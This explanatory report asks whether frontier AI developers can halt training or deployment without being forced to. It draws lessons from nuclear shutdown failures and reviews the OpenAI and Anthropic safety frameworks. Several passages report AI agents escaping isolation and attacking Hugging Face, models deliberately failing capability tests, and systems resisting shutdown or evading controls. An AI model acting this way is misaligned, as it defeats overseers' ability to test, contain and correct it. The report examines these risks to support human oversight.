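# Whether AI developers can shut down their own systems at a superintelligence threshold without being forced to

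## What it means for an AI developer to stop

A stop is any halt to the training, internal use or public deployment of a model. It can range from delaying one training run by a few weeks to closing the company. Several frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far) have said they would stop if a system became too dangerous. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

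Much of the doubt that a company could keep such a promise without a government order comes from people inside the companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was more skeptical of the warnings, pointing out that technology companies have long asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists for the opposite.

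In November, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident lay behind the delay. A developer can therefore delay training without being forced to, but this doesn't settle whether it could stop when it would lose the most by stopping.

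The word "can" also covers two questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of its work on AI governance distinguishes an "off switch", the capacity to shut AI development down, from a "halt", the use of that capacity. MIRI has whole countries in mind, but the distinction applies just as well to a single company, which may have the capacity and never use it.

### Training, running and releasing a model

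Developers build a large language model in stages. The longest and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic capabilities from a very large dataset. Developers then do reinforcement learning runs, which reward the model for succeeding at tasks. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and feeds them input, which is called inference. Even then, the model only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the email account carries it out. Whoever controls that program can stop the action by revoking its access or cutting its connection. The weights survive, though, and anyone with a copy and enough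 chips can start the model again.

Deployment means putting a model to use, inside the company or outside it. Staff and automated agents inside the company use the model to write code and run experiments. Customers use it through an app or a paid API. If the developer publishes the weights, people can also download the model and run it themselves, and the developer cannot switch off those copies.

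An AI system can be dangerous before its developer releases it to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test with about 1,200 agents, each supposedly cut off from the rest. They began exchanging messages anyway and escaped to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has a test for it, so instead of a single superintelligence threshold, developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, written down in advance, at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. Altman and Brockman propose a series of these thresholds, and want the criteria for passing the first to concern whether people can still monitor what the models do.

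Developers have good reason to put the line well below superintelligence. AI systems already help to build their successors, and if they come to do most of that work, each generation could arrive faster than the last, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei said in November that models could not yet create their next versions without human involvement but might soon be able to, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The same article cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. At double speed, models would improve as much during a two-month safety review as they previously did in four months.

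*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, defines a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. By that definition, a model that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research is already a reason to stop.

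### Five acts that share one name

News reports use "pause" and "shut down" for at least five different acts, and each leaves something running.

A developer can end a training run, or decline to begin one, as Anthropic did in November. Its older models stay in service, and research below the scale of the cancelled run continues. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei conceded in the notes to his essay that smaller experiments at Anthropic went on and would recover some, but not all, of the lost time. A developer that halts a run partway through normally also keeps saved copies of the unfinished weights and can resume from them.

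Withholding a finished model keeps it from the public, including criminals, but the company's staff and research agents can still use it. This kind of stop does almost nothing to prevent recursive self-improvement, because the model's most consequential work may happen inside the company. It also would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test.

Withdrawing a deployed model cuts off customers who depend on it. Anthropic withdrew two models under a government order in June 2026 and restored access in stages until July 1. It could restore them because withdrawing a model leaves its weights intact. Withdrawal also doesn't stop what the model has already started. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each of them.

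Ending internal use affects self-improvement more directly than any other way of stopping, and it is the hardest for outsiders to see. It too can be done partially. UNN reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and adopted a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to create later ones. The wait restricts only that use of the new model, and older models can keep assisting the researchers in the meantime.

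Closing the company ends all of its training and inference, unless someone buys the weights and chips and carries on, but it doesn't stop any of its rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if OpenAI shut down, another company or nation would build the dangerous system in its place.

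Slowing down is different from stopping. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that when Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", he specified that he did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time over safeguards and wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had, so a developer could follow his advice fully without ever stopping.

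### What counts as being forced

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. In this report, a developer is "required" to do so only under external coercion, meaning an order or a legal penalty from outside the company. Pressure from rivals, customers, staff or investors does not count, however strong, because hardly any decision by a large company would then be free.

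Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 was forced. The government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from the models, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it cut off everyone. This went further than the order required, but Anthropic had no narrower way to obey.

In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements, which began with memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. OpenAI faced no order and no penalty, so nobody coerced it under the definition above. The delay shows that a company can carry out a stop it disagrees with, but it is poor evidence that a developer will stop on its own judgement, because OpenAI's own judgement was to release the model.

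A company that stops under a voluntary agreement is not coerced as long as it can leave the agreement without legal penalty. Talk of a future law is political pressure, and a company that stops to prevent that law has still made its own choice. A formal notice that continuing will bring a penalty under an existing law is coercion, even if the penalty is never imposed.

Some stops are neither clearly voluntary nor clearly forced, because officials press a company to stop without saying what power they would use. The June directive was unpublished, and the government did not state its legal basis. In such conditions a company's lawyers may not know whether they are reading a request or an order, and a stop that follows is little evidence of whether the company would have stopped without being forced.

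### Four questions about any stop

Perez's main argument is that "kill switch" is a misleading phrase. A switch is a device, whereas stopping is a practice that also needs people, rules and evidence. He breaks it into four questions:

- What can anyone technically interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects? (He calls these technical affordances.)
- Who has the authority to interrupt it, and over whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
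- What evidence is enough to justify interrupting it? (Epistemic triggers.)
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? (Epistemic standing.)

The answers vary a good deal from one technology to another.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can anyone interrupt? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | One train, in coordination with the rest | One part; the others may keep running |
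| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each over a part |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible accident | Limits that engineers fixed in advance | Signals set out in rulebooks | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and regulators' | Passengers' and staff's | No settled answer; developer, deployer and user each know a part |

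The last column describes agents already at work across many firms' systems. A developer that halts its own training run has an easier task, closer to the chemical plant's, because one company gives the orders. But the weakness in the evidence row still applies in full. Perez adds that the system being tested can corrupt the evidence. In experiments, models have deliberately failed capability tests when passing would have blocked their release.

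The four questions correspond to four steps in stopping, each of which depends on the one before. First, there has to be a signal, meaning evidence that reaches somebody whose knowledge counts. Somebody with authority then has to decide to stop, and engineers have to carry out that decision with whatever means of interruption exist. Finally, the company has to maintain the stop until the reason for it has gone.

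A stop can fail at any of these points while everything else works. In one case, the missing part was the decision to stop. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button worked, was marked and could be pressed by anyone, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained airline pilots often fail to make the decision. By one estimate that Perez cites, only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. In the Hugging Face case, the signal was late. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without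 knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

To measure how often stops happen, Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the usual obstacle was a lack of legal authority for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and for agents. The incidents include cases involving vehicles, robots and biased risk scores, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about whether a laboratory would end a training run. The difference between types of harm is more useful because it suggests that removing one obstacle will often leave another in place.

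Maintaining a stop gets the least attention. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven, but none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. Perez also discusses a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to build an AI whose main goal is to be switched off, so that a system able to defeat its containment would shut itself down instead. The scheme protects people only if developers "immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point", which engineering cannot guarantee.

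### The main positions

Some hold that developers can stop alone. OpenAI's pledge never to build an uncontrollable superintelligence rests on this assumption, and Anthropic's six-week delay supports it on a small scale. Others think a developer can stop only if its rivals do. OpenAI also leans toward this view when it complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Yudkowsky and Soares believe developers will stop only if forced. They expect that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. Still others say developers should not stop at all. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

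Few of the people involved fit into a single category. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei delayed a model on his company's own initiative, but also that he says only law can secure wide compliance and considers a general halt unworkable and undesirable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts his position with that of Altman and Brockman, who would rely on standards agreed among the laboratories. Bessent's objection differs from the others because it would apply even if every developer were able to stop.

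## How reactors are shut down, and how shutdowns have failed

Nuclear power has a much longer record of emergency stops than AI does. Designers assume every reactor will sometimes have to stop within seconds, and government investigators publish what they find when a shutdown fails. Some failures involved broken equipment, and in others the people in charge hesitated to use equipment that worked.

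### What happens in a scram

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split further atoms. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so driving all of them into the core ends the chain reaction. This rapid shutdown is a scram. In a pressurized water reactor, such as the two at the Salem plant in New Jersey, it takes five steps:

1. Sensors measure quantities such as the water level in the steam generators. Several sensors watch each quantity, so that one broken instrument doesn't decide the matter.
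2. Logic circuits compare the readings with limits that engineers set in advance. If enough sensors agree that the plant has passed a limit, the circuits cut the voltage to a coil on each of two circuit breakers.
3. The loss of voltage releases a latch, and the breaker opens. The two breakers sit in series, so either one is enough.
4. The open breaker cuts the power that holds the rods above the core, and they fall in under their own weight.
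5. Pumps go on removing heat from the core.

A loss of power, whether from a cut cable or a blackout, drops the control rods and shuts down the reactor. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe. Operators can also trip the breakers by hand.

Cooling pumps still matter after a scram, or emergency shutdown, because the remains of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat. A reactor that was making 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about 200 just after the scram, and about 15 a day later. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the reactors that were running scrammed correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

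Chemical plants also have to control reactions that continue after a shutdown begins. If a reaction in a tank gives off heat, cutting power to the whole plant would stop the stirrer and the cooling water, and the tank could overheat until it burst. Operators instead close the feed valves, keep stirring and cooling, and release pressure through a relief line if they have to. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown.

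US regulations call a scram that fails when a plant needs it an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS). An anticipated transient is a disturbance that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as the loss of a pump. eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* defines an ATWS as such a disturbance followed by a failure of the part of the protection system that trips the reactor. Neither event has to be severe on its own, because the danger comes from the combination.

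For years people disagreed about how likely this was. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recounts that in the 1970s estimates of the failure rate for existing designs ranged from one in 1,000 reactor-years to well below one in a million. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, proposed changes. Reactor makers and utilities "vigorously opposed" them, according to a reactor safety expert quoted in the group's *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*.

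### Browns Ferry, 1980

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama were shutting the reactor down for routine maintenance. At about a third of full power, they scrammed it. The NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980) reports that 76 rods stopped short, all on the east side of the core. After a second scram, 59 were still partly out. The operators needed four scrams over 14 minutes to get every rod in.

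Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, reconstructed the cause for the NRC. Browns Ferry is a boiling water reactor, where water pressure pushes the rods up from below. Each rod has its own piston, valves and tank of pressurized water, so a fault in one should not affect the other 184. But each rising piston pushes out about three-quarters of a gallon of water from above it, and all the rods on one side of the core discharged that water into the same pipes, which had to be nearly empty for the rods to move freely.

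On the east side they were almost full, with room for about 40 gallons by Lanik's estimate, against a design capacity of roughly 300. The rods on that side needed room for about 70 gallons for their strokes alone, not counting leakage. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent.

The plant had float switches to scram the reactor automatically before too much water built up. The switches sat in a separate tank on the west side, and the east pipes drained into that tank through 150 feet of two-inch pipe with a total drop of about 19 inches. The tank could empty faster than the pipe filled it, so water could collect on the east side without reaching the switches. Lanik concluded that the switches could not have protected the east side even with every drain and vent clear.

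Investigators concluded that water was already in the tank because it reached its trip level in 19 seconds, compared with 42 to 54 seconds after earlier scrams. They never established why the water had collected. The most likely explanation was a blocked drain or vent. The first scram may have flushed out the blockage, or workers may have removed it during the inspection that followed. The plant's emergency instructions had no guidance for a scram that failed or only partly worked.

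NRC analysts then found another way the pipes could fill. If the air pressure holding the valves shut fell, the valves could open slightly and let water in without moving the rods. Within a few minutes, the plant could lose its ability to scram, probably during a disturbance that required a scram. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to install an automatic scram on low air pressure.

### Salem, 1983

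No routine reading revealed the fault at Browns Ferry, but the evidence at Salem 1 was on a printout that nobody read closely enough.

On 22 February 1983 the reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The sensors and logic worked, but both breakers stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The staff investigated why the operator had acted but missed that the automatic system had failed, and they restarted the reactor the next day. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and the manual shutdown took about 25 seconds.

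According to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the plant's staff discovered the earlier failure on 26 February. Questions from NRC inspectors led them to recheck the computer's record of 22 February, which showed that the breakers had not opened. The reactor had run for three days without a working automatic scram. The operator's quick reaction on 22 February had prevented any harm, but it also made the failure easier to miss.

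The breakers were designed to open when their coils lost voltage. The coils did lose voltage, but the design did not protect against friction, and the latches stuck. Dircks attributes the failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. Its work orders classed the breakers as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed the repairs.

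Two breakers had already failed at Salem's other reactor, one in a test in August 1982 and one during a real trip on 6 January 1983. The *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that plants had also reported single failures of this type to the NRC and to Westinghouse, the manufacturer. When one breaker of a pair sticks, the other still shuts the reactor down, so people can mistake a serious warning for a minor repair. That January, workers cleaned and lubricated the latches at Salem 1 under a Westinghouse representative's supervision. The breakers worked on 20 February, and both failed two days later.

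The operators could still shut the reactor down because their manual control also used a second coil, the shunt trip, which opens a breaker when it receives voltage. The automatic signal did not reach that coil. After Salem, engineers connected the automatic signal to it, as the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* describes, so that a breaker no longer depended on a single mechanism.

The NRC (1983) told Senator Joseph Biden that the events had posed no serious threat at such low power. It said that at full power, pressure in the reactor system would have risen considerably unless the operators acted promptly. NRC staff had assumed that a scram would fail about three times in 100,000 attempts, and the Salem failures roughly doubled that estimate. The commission proposed an $850,000 penalty and blamed too little involvement by management.

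It also set conditions for restarting. Each new latch assembly had to pass 25 tests at the manufacturer's and ten more after installation, and staff had to test the breakers within 24 hours before every startup. Despite these conditions, one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, doubted that the plant had found and fixed the underlying causes. He said the documents supporting the restart had left out some of the most important safety violations.

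### Why a backup has to be different

The NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62, its rule on failed scrams, in 1984. Pressurized water reactors must have separate equipment that starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and shuts off the turbine if the scram fails. Some designs also need a second scram system. Boiling water reactors must have another way to insert the control rods, a system that injects neutron-absorbing boron, and equipment that automatically shuts off the pumps that circulate water through the core.

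Dircks reports an analysis showing that if the turbine stops within about a minute and a half of a loss of feedwater, pressure stays within design limits even when the rods don't move. The turbine requirement therefore reduces the harm from a failed scram without relying on the equipment that failed.

The rule requires this backup equipment to be "diverse", not just duplicated, because a second breaker of the same design, maintained by the same people, can stick for the same reason as the first. In 1988 the Brunswick plant installed a backup whose trip units, the devices that decide when a reading has passed its limit, resembled those in the main system. Reactor owners argued that this should count as diverse, but the NRC (1990) rejected their appeal.

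At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the shutdown rods at first strengthened the chain reaction, so more rods of the same kind would have made things worse. The rods had graphite sections below their neutron-absorbing sections. In that reactor, graphite helped sustain the chain reaction, while water absorbed some of the neutrons. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods, leaving water at the bottom of the channels. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite descended first and pushed the water out. This strengthened the reaction in the lower core before the absorbing sections could reach it. The reactor was already unstable, and its power surged within seconds.

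Engineers had seen this effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but no one had corrected the design. The button worked when the rods were in their usual positions, but it was dangerous in the unusual state the reactor was in when the operators pressed it.

### When people hesitate

In 2001 the NRC had the power to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio but hesitated to use it. Other plants had found cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rod drives into the reactor vessel, and the NRC asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December, but then compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

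When workers examined the vessel after the shutdown, they found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made its decision in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed that conclusion.

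The lining held, so the delay caused no accident. But workers had to stop the reactor to inspect the vessel, so the NRC could not get the strongest evidence for a shutdown beforehand. An AI developer may face the same problem if examining a model properly takes months and nobody will allow that time until the examination has found something. A company deciding for itself also bears the losses from stopping more directly than a regulator does.

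Airline pilots face a smaller version of this choice when they approach a runway too fast, too high or with the aircraft wrongly configured. They land anyway in about 97% of these unstable approaches, and because most of those landings end safely, pilots can come to think the go-around rule is overcautious. They have the authority and equipment to go around, but doing so means giving up a landing that will probably be safe. A company faces a similar trade-off when it withholds a model it expects to be harmless.

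### What happens when safeguards share a weakness

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared drain or the same neglected maintenance. Engineers call this fraction *beta*. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is:

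*beta* × *p* + ((1 − *beta*) × *p*)²

With these numbers, the shared cause adds 0.0001 to the probability that both channels fail, and independent failures add less than 0.000001. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if all failures were independent. Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause disables all three. Making each channel ten times more reliable makes joint failure only about ten times rarer, provided *beta* stays the same.

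Whether to treat the two trip breakers as independent was a practical question for the NRC. Its staff used two models to calculate how often plants should test them, one that assumed independence and one that treated the pair as a single system.

An AI company's safety checks could easily fail from a shared cause. One team may test a model's capabilities, another may look for signs of deception, and a committee may review both sets of results. If they all rely on the same evaluations, a model that deliberately underperforms can mislead all of them. If they share a budget and a release date, an earlier release leaves them all with less time. If they share an employer, the same executive can overrule any of them.

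Nobody has measured *beta* for such checks, or how often each check misses a dangerous model, but an invented example shows how much shared causes can matter. Suppose two reviews each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If they were independent, both would miss it one time in 100. If half of each review's misses came from a shared cause, both would miss it about one time in 19. Adding the second review would then reduce misses by about half instead of by 90%.

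Outside evaluators reduce this problem only to the extent that they differ from the developer's own. If they run the developer's tests on a version of the model that the developer selects, they can fail for many of the same reasons, even though they work for someone else. As at Brunswick, the backup's independence depends on which of its parts resemble the original. An evaluator who designs separate tests and has separate funding removes more of the shared causes of failure than a second internal committee does.

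### A system that might resist

A reactor does not resist being shut down, but a sufficiently capable AI system might notice the safeguards around it and work against them. The failure rates above cover chance faults, so they would not apply in that case.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats a reactor scram as a useful model for accidents. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for cases such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to intervene, where the danger ends once the agents are disconnected. An AI system that adapts to its operators' response needs a different approach, because it might leave dormant copies on other machines or persuade people to relax their controls.

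Researchers disagree about how likely such resistance is. The usual argument is that an AI system cannot achieve most goals once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals of different importance, and that staying on could serve one while harming another, so the agent won't necessarily pursue survival overall. This weakens the general prediction that AI agents will resist shutdown, but it doesn't explain away the experiments, which Gruetzemacher also cites, in which particular systems did resist.

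*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to be switched off, which is meant to remove its motive for resisting shutdown. Useful work would be a secondary goal, pursued if the AI cannot shut itself down. This design makes stopping the default outcome, as it is for a breaker that opens when it loses power.

Conitzer would place the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible. Developers would make sure that any worrying ability gave the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public website that releases the AI after a single visit. If the AI gained free access to the internet, or manipulated somebody into opening the page,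 it could reach the button immediately. A weaker system would stay in the inner sandbox and continue its work.

He sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level at which four conditions hold:

- Any system at or above that lower level can escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between the two levels before building anything stronger.
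- That system does escape, and immediately presses the button.
- The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, no dangerous system gets built, because a weaker one will have shut itself down and ended development first. Conitzer admits that they are strong. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and a sudden jump in capability could skip the test. Training might also produce a system that only appears to want shutdown.

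Conitzer worries that developers would not keep to the last condition. After each shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, until it becomes dangerous in a way they had not foreseen. Salem's staff unknowingly did something similar when they restarted a reactor a day after its automatic protection had failed. An AI company could do it knowingly, under pressure from waiting customers and from rivals that are still training their systems.

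Conitzer thinks his technique might help alongside other safeguards, even without the guarantee. That seems reasonable, since a voluntary shutdown would be a dramatic warning and might come while the system was still manageable. But the warning would help only if the company was prepared to act on it.

### Physics, regulators and trip points

The people who ran the first reactor understood it well enough to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the supplement to their book. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago, with few of the protections of a modern plant. Fermi announced in advance that pulling one control rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without leveling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising some 16,000-fold,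 before he shut the reactor down.

He also knew how close he could safely get to an uncontrollable reaction. The reaction was growing by 0.06% with each generation of neutrons, and at roughly 0.65% it would have grown too fast for anyone to control. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as he could model the reaction. If they are right, a developer cannot calculate how much room remains before a system becomes uncontrollable, and would have to stop much earlier than a reactor operator does to be equally safe.

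Reactor operators also had far more practice. The NRC's letter to Biden assumed about ten scram demands per reactor each year, which implies hundreds of chances a year across the US fleet to discover a fault. AI developers have very few comparable stops to learn from. Five stops without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, because at that rate five successes in a row would happen about one time in 20.

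The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could require every plant to act on one plant's failure. Five days after Browns Ferry, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to test their shutdown systems. Tests at other reactors soon revealed problems with the vents. By October, the NRC had issued orders to 16 facilities whose responses it considered inadequate. An AI developer that finds a flaw in its shutdown procedure can tell its rivals but cannot make them check theirs.

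In one respect, a training run is easier to stop than a reactor. Idle chips need no emergency cooling, and a saved copy of the weights lets the company resume later, so a mistaken stop does little physical damage. Deciding when to stop is the harder problem. The Browns Ferry reactor was set to shut down when the water in a tank reached 50 gallons, but the switches that measured the water were in the wrong place. AI developers don't yet have an agreed quantity to measure, and they have to test a system that may be able to influence the result.

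## Written thresholds and whether a developer would know it had crossed one

AI developers' safety frameworks are published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Testers evaluate a model, and somebody compares the results with a written description of a dangerous ability. If the two match, the company has a duty to respond, which at the highest thresholds can mean stopping. A reactor's protection system also compares a measurement with a limit, but it responds automatically. The process in a safety framework is slower and relies mostly on people, nearly all of whom work for the company that wrote the threshold.

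### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the most explicit commitments to stop development. The company tracks three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, where severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a way of causing such harm that has no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

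The halt applies only until OpenAI specifies a standard, which it can do by writing one down. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI could not properly resume with only a written standard. But OpenAI also decides what counts as sufficient, so it sets the condition for ending its own halt.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it has chosen in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group considers all the evidence, not only the scores, and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. It then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them. A committee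 of the board provides oversight.

OpenAI runs these tests before each major deployment, including when it deploys a significant new agent internally. It tests a model earlier in training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. The duty to halt development therefore depends on someone first predicting that an unfinished model needs testing.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Since the halt lasts until OpenAI's safeguards meet a standard, lowering the standard could shorten the halt.

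### A line that experts read differently

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critique posted online when OpenAI adopted this wording, called the Critical threshold "extremely high" and the High threshold vague.

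Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, several AI safety experts thought the models involved had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the threshold's wording supported that view, since the models had attacked for days and chained several unknown flaws together. But he also thought OpenAI could argue that "all severity levels" requires a deeper kind of flaw than the ones the models used, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold. In September it said a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated as Critical.

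An earlier dispute concerned the High threshold. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards against misbehavior by GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. Both sides could therefore cite the text, but only OpenAI could decide which reading to follow.

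In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't finish in time. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still using the rating when it released another model on 5 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document written partly for European law, leaves the older framework in place as the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

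### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined ascending AI Safety Levels and the protections each one required. If the company's models improved faster than its protections, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). That December, OpenAI (2023) published a first, "beta" version of its own framework, under which it would continue developing a model only if the risk stayed below Critical after safeguards.

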